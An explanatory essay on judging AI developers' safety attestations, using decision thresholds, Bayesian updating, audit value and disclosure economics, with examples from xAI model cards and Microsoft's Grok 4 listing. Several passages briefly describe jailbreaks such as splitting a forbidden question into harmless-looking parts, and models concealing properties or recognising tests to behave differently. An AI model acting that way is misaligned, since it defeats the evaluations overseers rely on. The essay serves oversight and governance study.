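# When to accept an AI developer's safety attestations if its ability to enforce its safeguards is uncertain

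## What a safety attestation claims and who has to decide on it

A safety attestation is an AI developer's formal statement, made for others to rely on, that a safeguard exists, that it works, or that the developer will apply it under some future condition. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as a misuse filter, an access limit, or a team that monitors usage. Attestations appear in model cards (technical notes published alongside a model), contracts, regulatory filings, and safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which safeguards a developer will apply at each level of model capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published such a framework.

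Safety attestations matter more than they used to because developers have changed their argument for releasing models. A company could once say that its model was too weak to help anyone build a weapon. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all conceded that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. All four responded by pointing to their safeguards, so their argument for release now depends mostly on those safeguards working.

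Suppose a developer attests that a filter on its model blocks dangerous biology requests, and a cloud marketplace, where businesses rent models from many suppliers, has to decide whether to list the model. The marketplace is the relying party, meaning whoever must act on the attestation. Its staff have the developer's statement and perhaps a percentage, but they don't have the filter's code, the developer's test prompts, or the logs of what got through last week. They would most like to know the developer's enforcement capacity, which is its ability to make the safeguard hold in practice and to notice when it fails. This requires a good filter and people who keep it switched on across every route into the model, read the alerts, and have the authority to cut off a paying customer.

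The word "attestation" comes from conformity assessment, which means showing that products meet stated requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European cloud project, reproduces the 2020 international definition, which is issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. Under that definition, the statement alone gives no contractual or legal guarantee. AI attestations often don't meet even this definition, because nobody has specified the requirement. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that company frameworks list general safeguards, such as refusal training and the monitoring of inputs and outputs, without specifying which of them suit biological risks.

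Verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether an attested claim is true. An audit is a structured verification by an independent party, who uses non-public information and states a conclusion. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) does not count a consultant who works under a company's control as independent, and classes the consultant as part of the company's own, first-party assessment. Access to non-public information matters because most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products, which, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out, rarely reveal under what conditions the developer ran a test or whether it held back a bad result.

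The present discussion goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), an April 2020 report by fifty-nine researchers from AI companies, universities and research institutes. They observed that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but outsiders could not easily tell whether anyone followed them. They compared this with air travel, where passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions around the manufacturer far more than its publicity. They proposed that developers make verifiable claims, defined as falsifiable statements on which evidence and arguments can bear, and listed ten mechanisms to support such claims, from third-party audits to secure hardware. They feared that without these mechanisms people would swing between blind trust and blind rejection.

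### Intention, ability and self-knowledge

The marketplace's staff can doubt the developer's intention (does it mean what it says?), its ability (can it do what it says?) and its self-knowledge (can it tell whether it is succeeding?). There is a precedent for this division in the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, which drew on a widely cited account by Mayer and others that named benevolence, integrity and ability as the pillars of trustworthiness. A developer may adopt admirable principles, but it also needs the skills and resources to act on them, and enough transparency and incentive to follow through. Mayer's account does not list self-knowledge separately, which is a real gap when it is applied to AI. The 2026 auditing paper attributes the shortcomings of developers' internal evaluations to misaligned incentives and to developers' limited ability to understand and anticipate the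 risks of their own systems. The second problem would remain even if every developer were honest.

The familiar reason to doubt a safety attestation is that the developer may intend to deceive. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who falsely advertises a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's behaviour. They propose that the developer run the agent and an open-source guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that signs a record of the code it ran. Any user can then check the signature offline and confirm that the response came after the guardrail had run. This stops a developer from claiming that the guardrail ran when it didn't, but Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer can still jailbreak its own guardrail. The guardrail may also be a poor one,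 even if the developer is honest.

Now suppose the developer is sincere. It built the biology filter, switched it on and wants it to work, but a user gets past it by splitting one forbidden question into six that look harmless. The developer meant its attestation but could not enforce the safeguard. The ability to enforce safeguards can also vary sharply with the setting. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful requests in chat, and of 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the configuration, when users add a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around refusals). The rate is 0.30 on AgentHarm, a test in which the model acts as an agent and receives explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud or cybercrime. xAI published both sets of results, so the gap is no reason to suspect it of lying. But a customer who read only the chat figures and then deployed the model as an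 agent would expect far too few violations.

A developer can do everything it promised and still not know whether its safeguards work. Suppose its engineers test the filter on a few thousand prompts they wrote themselves. The filter catches nearly all of them, and the monitoring logs show no incidents. But the monitor may miss the same unfamiliar phrasings as the filter, and then the logs would look the same whether or not harmful prompts were getting through. The engineers could therefore report in good faith that the filter works when it doesn't.

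Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that clean tests cannot prove a model lacks a property, because a model that conceals the property during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. They call a safety claim fragile when an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or when the evidence does not support the step from test to claim. A fragile claim may well be true. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for establishing bounds on bias or showing that a capability is present. The biology filter seems to fall in between. Its refusal rate on a given set of prompts is easy to measure, but the claim that no determined user can get past it is a claim of absence. The obstacle to proving that claim is the ingenuity of attackers rather than concealment by the model.

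Doubts about a developer's honesty should be kept separate from doubts about whether its safeguards work, because they call for different responses. The threat of a fine may well deter a developer from lying, but it does much less when an honest developer doesn't know that its filter leaks.

### What would make an attestation false

Attestations also differ in what they are about, and xAI's published documents happen to contain examples of each kind.

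xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says that the company deploys the model in its API, the interface through which other firms' software calls the model, with input filters against abuse. This is a claim about the present, and it would be false if the filters were off or covered only part of the traffic, but it could be true even if they caught nothing. It covers only xAI's own API, so a marketplace that hosts the model on its own servers would have to ask whether the filters come with it.

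LatchBio, a biology software company, later tested the safeguards of a newer model, Grok 4.6. Its *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that nearly all of the refusals came from the model itself rather than from blocks at the system or API level. xAI has cited these tests as showing that Grok 4.6 refuses dangerous queries more reliably than any other frontier system tested. That may be right, but a relying party can learn very little from it about whether a filter contributes anything. Claims about the present also become outdated, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn in the auditing paper that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

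A claim about test results is false if the developer misreports the numbers or ran the tests on a different version of the model. The more common problem is probably that readers infer too much from a true result. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI states that its input filter refuses "almost all direct requests" about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. That statement gives no exact refusal rate and doesn't cover indirect requests. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which covers an earlier model, xAI explained that it measures the filter's refusal rate on an internal dataset of single-turn prompts, so the test doesn't cover a user who works up to the question over ten turns. Companies also vary in how much they disclose. The Effective Altruism Forum post credits OpenAI and especially Anthropic with decent evidence that their biology safeguards are robust, but says that Google DeepMind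 had published almost nothing about its own and that xAI had not explained what its "filters" were or how well they worked.

A promise about future conduct, such as "We will pause if the model reaches this capability", is neither true nor false when the developer writes it, though it may already be insincere. It becomes false if the model reaches the capability and the developer carries on. ISO/IEC use "verification" for events that have already occurred and results already obtained, and "validation" for claims about an intended future use. Validation confirms that a claim is plausible. That seems the right expectation for a promise to pause, since an outsider can judge whether the developer is likely to keep it and check afterwards whether it did.

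A developer's promise can be checked afterwards only if it is specific enough for someone to tell whether it was broken. In its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), xAI wrote that it intended to design "adequate safeguards" into Grok before general release, and to set its thresholds for misuse risk in a future version of the document. Without a threshold for "adequate", it is hard to name an event that would have shown the statement to be false. The sample claims in the 2020 report range from a promise to follow specified data-usage protocols, which an outsider with access to the records could check, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which is too vague to check against records.

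### Who relies on attestations, and what they can do

The cloud marketplace is one of several relying parties. Each can accept the attestation as it stands, accept it with limits, verify it first, or refuse it, but these options look different depending on the party's position.

| Relying party | What it decides | Accepting with limits | Verifying first | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether deployment may go ahead | Restricts users, functions or duration | Demands test records or sends inspectors | Blocks the release, where the law allows |
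| Government buyer | Whether to buy | Buys for low-risk work only | Makes an audit a condition of the contract | Buys elsewhere |
| Cloud provider | Whether to host or list the model | Opens it to selected customers, adds its own filter | Runs its own tests | Leaves it out of the catalogue |
| Insurer | Whether to cover AI harms, and at what price | Caps the cover | Asks for an audit before quoting | Excludes AI harms |
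| Customer | Whether to build on the model | Keeps it away from sensitive tasks | Tests it on the intended use | Picks another model |
| Rival developer | Whether to keep up its own precautions | Matches them for a fixed period | Seeks mutual inspection | Assumes that its competitor is cutting corners |

Some insurers already refuse to cover any AI-related harms, according to the 2026 auditing paper. Rival developers are the least obvious of the parties who have to decide on an attestation. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that competitors, whether companies or countries, want to know that others are taking precautions, because it is easier to play safe when everyone else does. A rival that disbelieves a true attestation may therefore do harm by needlessly cutting its own precautions.

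Microsoft worked through several of these options with one model, xAI's Grok 4. In August 2025, *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) relayed a report from The Verge that "red team" testers, who attack a system to find its faults, had come back with "ugly" safety findings about the model. Microsoft gave selected customers a private preview instead of launching the model fully. This is staged access, in which the relying party limits permission by users, functions or time and widens it as evidence arrives. Microsoft later made the model generally available. Its *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* described a month of joint work with xAI, safety tests and compliance checks, and a Microsoft content filter that is on by default.

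Microsoft is blunter in its catalogue entry for the model, *Grok 4* (2025), where it discloses that its evaluations found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and offered in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft also warns that its filter may not cover every category of harm and tells customers to run their own evaluations before putting the model into production.

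Microsoft checked the model, disliked some of what it found, and still listed the model with a filter and a warning. That can be reasonable, depending on what the relying party stands to gain from access and lose from a failure. Together, these determine its acceptance threshold, which is the lowest probability of the safeguards working that makes granting access better than refusing it. But the warning also left part of the decision to customers, many of whom could not test a model the way Microsoft can.

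### Why anyone accepts a developer's word

Relying parties still have decent reasons to use attestations. The developer trained the model, runs the filter and reads the logs, so it usually knows more about all of them than any outsider could learn in a few weeks. An attestation shares some of that knowledge with relying parties at little effort or expense.

Much of the evidence is also confidential for good reason. A developer's records may contain trade secrets and users' personal data. Evidence about a biology filter is even harder to share, because a full set of test prompts is close to a list of dangerous questions, and a description of what the filter misses would help people evade it. The auditing paper notes that developers already withhold details of their chemical and biological threat models for these reasons. Brundage and colleagues accepted in 2020 that such concerns are justified,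 but added that problems arise when they give developers an incentive to evade scrutiny. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is protecting legitimate secrets or hiding a weak filter.

Checking an attestation is slow and expensive. The more confidence the relying party wants, the more an audit costs. If only careful developers pay for audits, they bear a cost that their less careful competitors avoid. A customer choosing a model for next month's product launch can't have every supplier investigated.

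A specific attestation can also make a developer easier to hold to account later. *Position* (2026), a paper on common protocols for AI governance, proposes that developers or accredited third parties digitally sign the important entries in a model's documentation, such as the model version, test results and audit records. Regulators and customers would then have to trust the chain of signatures rather than the developer's word, and anyone could prove that an entry was false, whereas today they can only dispute it. The scheme makes deceit riskier, but signed results can still be misleading, because a developer that tested its filter on overly easy prompts could sign the flattering result in good faith.

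## How sure a relying party must be, and when checking is worth its cost

The cloud marketplace that received an attestation about a biology filter will never be certain that the filter works. Its staff need to know how likely the filter must be to work before they should list the model rather than reject it, and whether they should investigate further first. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, answers both questions fairly simply, but the answers depend on numbers that the staff may struggle to defend.

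### The acceptance threshold

Let B be the benefit of granting access if the safeguards work, and L the loss from granting it if they fail, with refusal counted as zero. If p is the probability that the safeguards work, granting access is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when

p > L / (B + L)

and the fraction on the right is the acceptance threshold. Take an illustrative case with invented numbers, where B is 10 and L is 90. The threshold is 90/100, or 0.90, so the marketplace should list the model only if it is more than 90% sure that the filter works.

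The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B. If the loss from a failure equals the benefit from a success, the threshold is 0.50, and if the loss is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.99. Two relying parties can therefore be equally confident in an attestation and still reasonably differ on whether to accept it.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, set out the same formula for a clinician who must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively. Refusing access is like aggressive treatment, since both are burdensome precautions that turn out to be needless if nothing is wrong. Engineers sometimes set the threshold directly. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) proposes approving a controller only if the probability that it meets its reliability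 requirement reaches a chosen level, such as 0.95. A threshold of 0.95 implies that a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and it seems better to state such a ratio openly so that others can dispute it.

### What an attestation adds

Suppose that before reading the attestation, the marketplace's staff put the probability that the filter works at 0.70. This prior is too low to justify granting access. How much the attestation should raise it depends on how much more often developers attest when their safeguards work than when they fail.

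Imagine 1,000 similar developers, of whom 700 have working safeguards and 300 have failing ones. If all 700 attest, and only 5% of the other 300 do, perhaps because the rest fear getting caught, then 15 of the 715 attestations are false. The updated probability that an attesting developer has working safeguards, called the posterior, is 700/715, or about 0.98. This is above 0.90, so the marketplace should list the model.

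Now suppose that all 1,000 developers are honest. Each tests its own safeguards and attests only if they pass, but the tests have a false-pass rate (the probability that a check approves failing safeguards) of 50%. So 150 developers with failing safeguards attest in good faith, and the posterior is 700/850, or 0.82. Full access would be worth about −7.6 on average, so the marketplace should refuse it even though every developer is honest.

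Bayes' rule, the formula behind these updates, is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the safeguards work divided by the probability that they fail. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the safeguards work than if they fail. A relying party can therefore work out how strong the evidence must be before seeing any. The marketplace starts at odds of 7 to 3 and needs 9 to 1, so it needs evidence with a ratio of at least 3.9. The attestation has a ratio of 20 in the first case and only 2 in the second. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, derives the same kind of requirement for tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output.

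Even a careful, honest developer can easily have a false-pass rate of 50% when failures are rare. If a filter lets through a fraction h of harmful requests, the chance that it blocks all n independent test prompts is (1 − h)^n. Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If 1% of harmful requests get through, testing with the full set misses the problem only 0.5% of the time, but this rises to 59% at a leak rate of 0.1% and 95% at 0.01%. By the same formula, 520 prompts would miss a leak rate of one request in 750 about half the time. Bringing the miss rate below 5% takes about 300 prompts at a leak rate of 1%, and about 30,000 at 0.01%.

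These figures overstate what most real tests show, because evaluators tend to write many prompts from a few templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 variants per template and a modest correlation between their results, the prompts provide only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. A clean result also doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate in actual use unless the test prompts resemble what users and attackers will send.

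### What an audit is worth

The marketplace could commission an audit before deciding. Suppose the audit catches 80% of the failing safeguards that passed their developers' own tests, and wrongly fails 5% of working ones. Of the 850 honest developers who attested, 665 with working safeguards and 30 with failing ones would pass. Passing the audit raises the probability that a developer's safeguards work from 0.82 to 0.96, so the marketplace can list the model.

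Without the audit, the marketplace would refuse everyone and gain nothing. With it, the 665 correct approvals bring in 10 each and the 30 wrong ones cost 90 each, for an average gain of about 4.6 across the 850 decisions. The marketplace should therefore pay up to 4.6 per decision for the audit. A perfect check would be worth 8.2 per decision.

This follows the standard definition of the value of information, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives as the amount by which a signal could reduce the decision-maker's expected loss if used optimally. A check that cannot change the decision therefore has no value, even if it is informative. In the example, an audit that catches less than about 51% of the remaining failures leaves the posterior below 0.90 even after a pass, so the marketplace would refuse full access whatever the auditor found.

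Testing can also be a waste when the relying party is already confident enough. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. If the marketplace's audit costs 2, it is worth buying when the probability that the filter works is between about 0.73 and 0.97.

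At the prior of 0.70, the marketplace should turn the developer away without an audit. The honest but unreliable attestation raises the probability to 0.82, which is too low to justify access but high enough to make an audit worth buying. If only 5% of developers with failing safeguards attest, the probability rises to 0.98, and the marketplace should list the model without an audit. These conclusions assume that the audit performs equally well in all three situations.

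### Auditors who share the developer's blind spots

The audit was valuable because it caught failures that the developer's own tests had missed. An auditor who relies on the developer's data will tend to miss the same failures. If such an auditor catches only 30% of the 150 failing developers, the other 105 pass, and the posterior after a pass is 665/770, or 0.86. This is below the threshold, so the marketplace still should not grant full access, even after paying for the audit.

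The weakness could be hard to see from the auditor's record. If someone tried this auditor on all 300 failing safeguards, it might catch the 150 that the developers' tests also catch, plus 45 of the rest, for a catch rate of 65%. Staff who used that rate and treated the audit as independent of the developer's tests would calculate a posterior of 0.93 and list the model. They would lose about 3.6 on average each time they did so. The relying party should ask how often the auditor catches what the developer missed. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* makes a similar point about a person who takes advice from an AI system, where what usually matters is the value of the person's and the system's information together, rather than the value of the system's information alone.

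A developer and an auditor can make the same errors without sharing data, for example if both start from the same account of how an attacker would behave. Kaur also describes how a model could recognise that it is being tested and adopt one policy for the whole evaluation. Every result would then depend on that policy, and extra tests could reveal no more than it allows. Kaur counts a repeat test as independent only if evaluators rerun the whole procedure with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over.

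To learn how good an auditor is, a relying party can ask for its catch rate on a positive control, a model known to have the flaw. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the catch rate. The relying party also needs the false alarm rate. Suppose a red team breaks into 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. It is then 9 times as likely to fail on an acceptable model as on an unacceptable one. For a second team with the same 90% catch rate that also breaks into 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 1.5.

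### The arithmetic of staged access

The marketplace can also offer staged access, opening the model only to a limited group of vetted customers. Suppose this brings a benefit of 4 if the filter works and a loss of 12 if it fails. Staged access is then worthwhile if the probability that the filter works is above 12/16, or 0.75. With the honest attestation, that probability is 0.82, so staged access is worth about 1.2.

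The audit was worth 4.6, so it is the better choice if it costs less than about 3.5. If it costs more, the marketplace should skip it and start with the limited group. Even the auditor who catches only 30% is now worth about 0.5, because a failed audit would stop the marketplace from granting staged access.

Staging helps here because it cuts the loss by much more than the benefit. A limit that reduced both by 60% would leave the threshold at 0.90. Having staging as an option also means that full access requires more confidence, because full access is better than refusal above 0.90 but better than staged access only above about 0.93. After a pass from the stronger auditor, the relying party's confidence exceeds both thresholds.

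Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the extra harm from cyberattacks if the public could use a model capable of carrying out a full network intrusion on its own. To keep that harm below one billion dollars, a benchmark borrowed from California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, a developer would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The researchers guessed many of the inputs and call the figure illustrative, but it suggests that keeping out most bad actors may not be nearly enough for some risks.

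They also stress that nobody can assume a trusted-access scheme achieves such a reduction. An auditor would have to measure how often vetting accepts the wrong people, users evade monitoring, and attackers take over legitimate accounts. A developer's promise to restrict access is therefore another attestation that needs the same scrutiny as the first. If the marketplace's limits leaked enough to raise the loss from a failure from 12 to above about 19, staged access would no longer be worth granting at 0.82.

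### Irreversible harm, waiting and outsiders

The threshold formula applies to a decision that must be made now or never, but a relying party can often wait. Suppose that a delay reduces the marketplace's benefit from 10 units to 8, and that the staff will know by the end of it whether the filter works. Waiting is then worth 8 if the filter works and nothing if it fails, so granting access immediately is better only if p is above about 0.98. The marketplace should therefore wait even after the successful audit, which left p at 0.96. Waiting is valuable because it avoids a large loss, L. If the marketplace could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble and undo most of the damage, L would be smaller and waiting would matter less, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

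But a delay has value only if somebody learns something during it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites two economic models that differ on when this happens. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the regulator's decisions don't affect how fast society learns about a technology, while in Gans's, society learns only if someone adopts it. Waiting makes more sense when lab tests can supply the evidence, since they can continue while an AI model is off the market. Evidence about real attackers may come only from use, which favours staged access.

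In Koh and Sanguanmoo's own model, a developer learns privately about a technology's dangers while developing it. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly, and development cannot be undone. The developer wants to go further than the regulator would, for example because others bear part of the harm. If disasters are rare and extreme, every period without one makes the developer a little more confident, which can be enough to keep it developing when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. They call this weak optimism.

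A year without a disaster can be weak evidence that a filter works. If a failing filter had a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster in its first year, a year without one would raise the marketplace's probability that the filter works from 0.82 to only 0.84. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend leaving the developer free up to a hard limit, and moving the limit only when the regulator's own beliefs change. If staged access follows this rule, a developer's growing confidence is no reason to admit more customers.

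Much of the harm from a failed biology filter would fall on people who never agreed to the deployment. The loss of 90 used so far includes their losses, but a marketplace that considers only its own interests would leave most of them out. If it would bear 20 of the 90 itself, in lost business and legal costs, its private threshold is 20/30, or 0.67. After the honest attestation, it would therefore list the model and expect to gain 4.7, while outsiders could expect to lose 12.4. Correcting the marketplace's probabilities would not help, because it has made no mistake in its reasoning. Either someone who counts the full loss must make the decision, or the marketplace must be liable for more of that loss.

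### Choosing without a defensible prior

The analysis so far depends heavily on the prior of 0.70, which the marketplace's staff might be unable to justify. Few developers have had their safeguards checked thoroughly enough to supply a reliable base rate. The prior also depends on the relying party's own rule for accepting attestations. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models firms that submit evidence to a regulator and shows that when the regulator makes approval easier, firms with less effective products find it worthwhile to apply. A marketplace that lowered its standards could therefore expect worse applicants than its past experience suggests.

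Some designs do not require a prior. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies licences whose value to a provider depends on test results. The regulator sets the terms so that non-compliant providers expect to lose their entry fee and compliant ones expect to profit. The paper proves that such a scheme can perfectly separate compliant from non-compliant providers only if every mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant. A checklist of separate tests often violates this condition, because a provider may be able to pass by switching at random between a model that fails one item and a model that fails another. The scheme also relies on non-compliant providers to know that they are non-compliant and stay away, so an honest developer that wrongly believes its filter works would pay the fee and enter.

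If the marketplace's staff have no single credible prior, they may still be able to defend a range, such as 0.4 to 0.9. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) reviews a literature in which three decision rules are prominent. To maximise expected value, the staff would have to settle on one probability, such as the original 0.70. Under maximin, they would choose the option whose worst result is best. Under minimax regret, they would choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from what the best option would have achieved.

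If the marketplace can only grant full access or refuse, applying minimax regret means comparing the midpoint of the range of probabilities with the threshold, as Dominitz and Manski show in their clinical example. The honest attestation turns the range of priors into posteriors from 0.57 to 0.95, and a pass from the stronger auditor narrows that range to between 0.86 and 0.99. The rules then give the following answers.

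| Rule | Attestation only, full access or refusal | Attestation and audit pass, full access or refusal | Attestation and audit pass, staged access also possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, prior of 0.70 | Refuse | Full access | Full access |
| Maximin over the range | Refuse | Refuse | Staged access |
| Minimax regret over the range | Refuse | Full access | Staged access |

Expected value uses everything the staff believe and weights each possibility by how likely they think it is. Because it rises linearly with p, they need only the average of the probabilities they consider plausible. But the result is only as good as the prior. Manski criticizes "incredible certitude", which is presenting exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions, and a prior of 0.70 written into a form can easily become an example. Staff under pressure to list a popular model could also choose a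 prior that produces the answer they want.

Maximin guarantees a minimum payoff, which is attractive if nobody could repair the worst outcome. It also limits a persuasive developer's influence, because raising the top of the probability range doesn't change the decision. However, the rule depends heavily on how the relying party describes the worst case. The table uses the least favourable probability in the range. If the staff instead use the worst outcome, a failed filter and a loss of 90, maximin requires them to refuse full access after any audit that could be wrong. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves more generally that maximin rules keep the status quo regardless of the data when even unlimited data might not settle the choice. A relying party that follows such a rule has no use for evidence, and developers gain nothing by improving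 their safeguards.

Minimax regret counts needless refusals as well as harmful approvals, so evidence can change the decision. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) recommends it because it avoids the "ultra-pessimism" of maximin. The weakness of minimax regret is that the decision depends entirely on the ends of the range, which are often the least certain numbers. If the staff lowered the bottom of their prior range from 0.4 to 0.3, the midpoint after a successful audit would fall just below 0.90, and the rule would switch from full access to refusal.

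*Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) argues that it is better to choose how much of an innovation to allow than to choose between all and nothing. If access can be partial, minimax regret would, by the paper's formula, give access to about 13% of customers after the attestation and about 71% after the audit. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) suggested a similar process for medicines, in which regulators would permit limited sales during long trials and expand them as evidence improved. The argument for partial access works if harm grows in proportion to the number of users, as side effects do. It is much weaker for a biology filter, because one malicious customer among the first 13% might be enough to cause the whole loss.

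None of these rules deals with failures that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski propose adding a "residual" state to the possibilities and setting bounds on how bad each option could be in it. They find that if the bounds are wide and the relying party gives the state enough weight, the extended expected-value rule may no longer rank the options. For the marketplace, an overlooked route to a loss of 900 instead of 90 would raise the threshold to 0.99, and the successful audit would not be enough to meet it, even with the original prior.

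Where the losses are better understood, strong evidence can make the choice of decision rule matter less. If the staff could defend a prior range of 0.5 to 0.9, the attestation and the audit together would raise every posterior above 0.90. Expected value, minimax regret and maximin over the range would then all favour full access over refusal.

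## When a developer's statement carries information

The last section's arithmetic depended on how often developers with failing safeguards attest anyway. An attestation was strong evidence when 5% of them did so and weak evidence when half did, but both rates were assumptions. Economists have studied what determines such rates for half a century, mostly for sellers, job applicants and drug companies, and four of their models apply fairly directly to AI developers. In its basic form, each model assumes that the speaker knows the truth about its own product, and the results change when a developer is unsure or mistaken.

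### Costless claims

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't check. If a developer earns 100 from a listing on the cloud marketplace whatever happens afterwards, it will claim that its biology filter works even if it knows that the filter doesn't. The claim therefore gives the marketplace's staff no reason to change their prior of 0.70.

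A developer's statement is more informative if the developer also loses when a safeguard fails. Suppose listing a model with a failing filter would cost the developer 150 in lost business, leaving it 50 worse off than if it hadn't listed the model. It would then have no reason to lie, so the marketplace could believe its statement without further evidence.

Most real cases probably fall between these two, and Crawford and Sobel worked out an example of how much information gets through. Suppose the filter's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the marketplace wants to open the model to a share of its customers equal to that quality. The developer always wants a share larger by b, which measures the conflict of interest. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual share and the one it prefers.

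The developer can't credibly report an exact quality, because it would always gain by exaggerating a little, but it can credibly report a coarse grade. If b is 0.1, it can tell the marketplace whether the quality is below or above 0.3, and the marketplace then opens the model to 15% of customers if it is below and 65% if it is above. A developer whose quality is exactly 0.3 wants 40%, halfway between the two shares, so developers below 0.3 prefer the smaller share and those above it prefer the larger one.

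N grades are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. That allows at most three grades when b is 0.05, and only one, which conveys no information, once b reaches 0.25. A relying party can demand an exact percentage, but if it can't check the answer, it should treat it as a coarse grade.

The conflict of interest between AI developers and everyone else could be large. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In an illustrative calibration, the period of rapid AI progress lasts 18 months when three laboratories race and 69 months under a common rule on research. The model covers the pace of research, not attestations, but a developer that would move nearly four times too fast may well want more access than its safeguards justify.

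In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker knows the truth. If a developer doesn't know the truth about its safeguards, the relying party can get only an honest report of what the developer believes, even when their interests match perfectly. The 850 developers in the last section were honest, but the marketplace still couldn't be more than 82% sure of their safeguards.

### Evidence that a developer can withhold

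Developers can often support a claim with evidence, such as a signed test report. Two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that sellers who can withhold such evidence but can't fake it have a strong incentive to disclose it.

Suppose that developers are split equally among three grades, and that each holds a report proving its grade. The safeguards work with probability 0.95 in the strong grade, 0.65 in the middle grade and 0.50 in the weak grade. The marketplace admits more customers when its estimate of that probability is higher. If no developer published its report, the marketplace would use the average, 0.70. Strong developers can do better by publishing, so they all do. The average among the remaining developers drops to 0.575, so the middle developers do better by publishing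 too. Only the weak developers stay silent, so the marketplace can infer that any silent developer is weak. Economists call this process unraveling.

Unraveling requires the marketplace to know that every developer has a report. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dropped that assumption. Suppose 900 of the 1,500 developers, spread evenly across the grades, have never tested their safeguards and have no way to prove it. The other 600 have reports, 200 in each grade. Strong developers still publish. But the marketplace can't distinguish middling and weak developers who keep quiet from the 900 untested ones, and the average for all 1,300 silent developers is 0.66. A middling developer could prove only 0.65, so it keeps quiet, and the unraveling stops after one step.

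An AI developer can plausibly claim not to have good evidence, because testing safeguards properly is difficult and expensive. It can also say that its evidence must stay secret. To get around this, Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm certain claims without sharing the evidence, rivals could exchange information a little at a time as trust grows, and whistleblowers anywhere in the world could earn generous rewards for exposing false claims. Whistleblowers would help most with Dye's problem, since a developer can't pretend that it never ran a test if its own employee has reported the result.

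Dye's result also implies that developers have less reason to test. If the marketplace treats silent developers as weak, a developer that doesn't know its grade gets an estimate of 0.50 without testing and an average of 0.70 with it, a gain of 0.20. If the marketplace gives silent developers 0.66, the developer can test, publish a strong result and withhold any other, for an average of 0.76. The gain is then only 0.10, and smaller still for a developer that already suspects bad news. The price of the tests, or the risk that a withheld result will come out in court, could easily outweigh that gain. The developer may then choose not to find out its grade, which economists call strategic ignorance.

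A law that required developers to publish every result they had, but didn't require them to test, could make this worse. The marketplace would know that silent developers hadn't tested and would give them the average estimate of 0.70. A test would yield the same estimate on average, so testing would cost developers money and gain them nothing. A relying party can restore the incentive by treating missing results as bad results, though this is harsh on honest developers that haven't yet had time to test.

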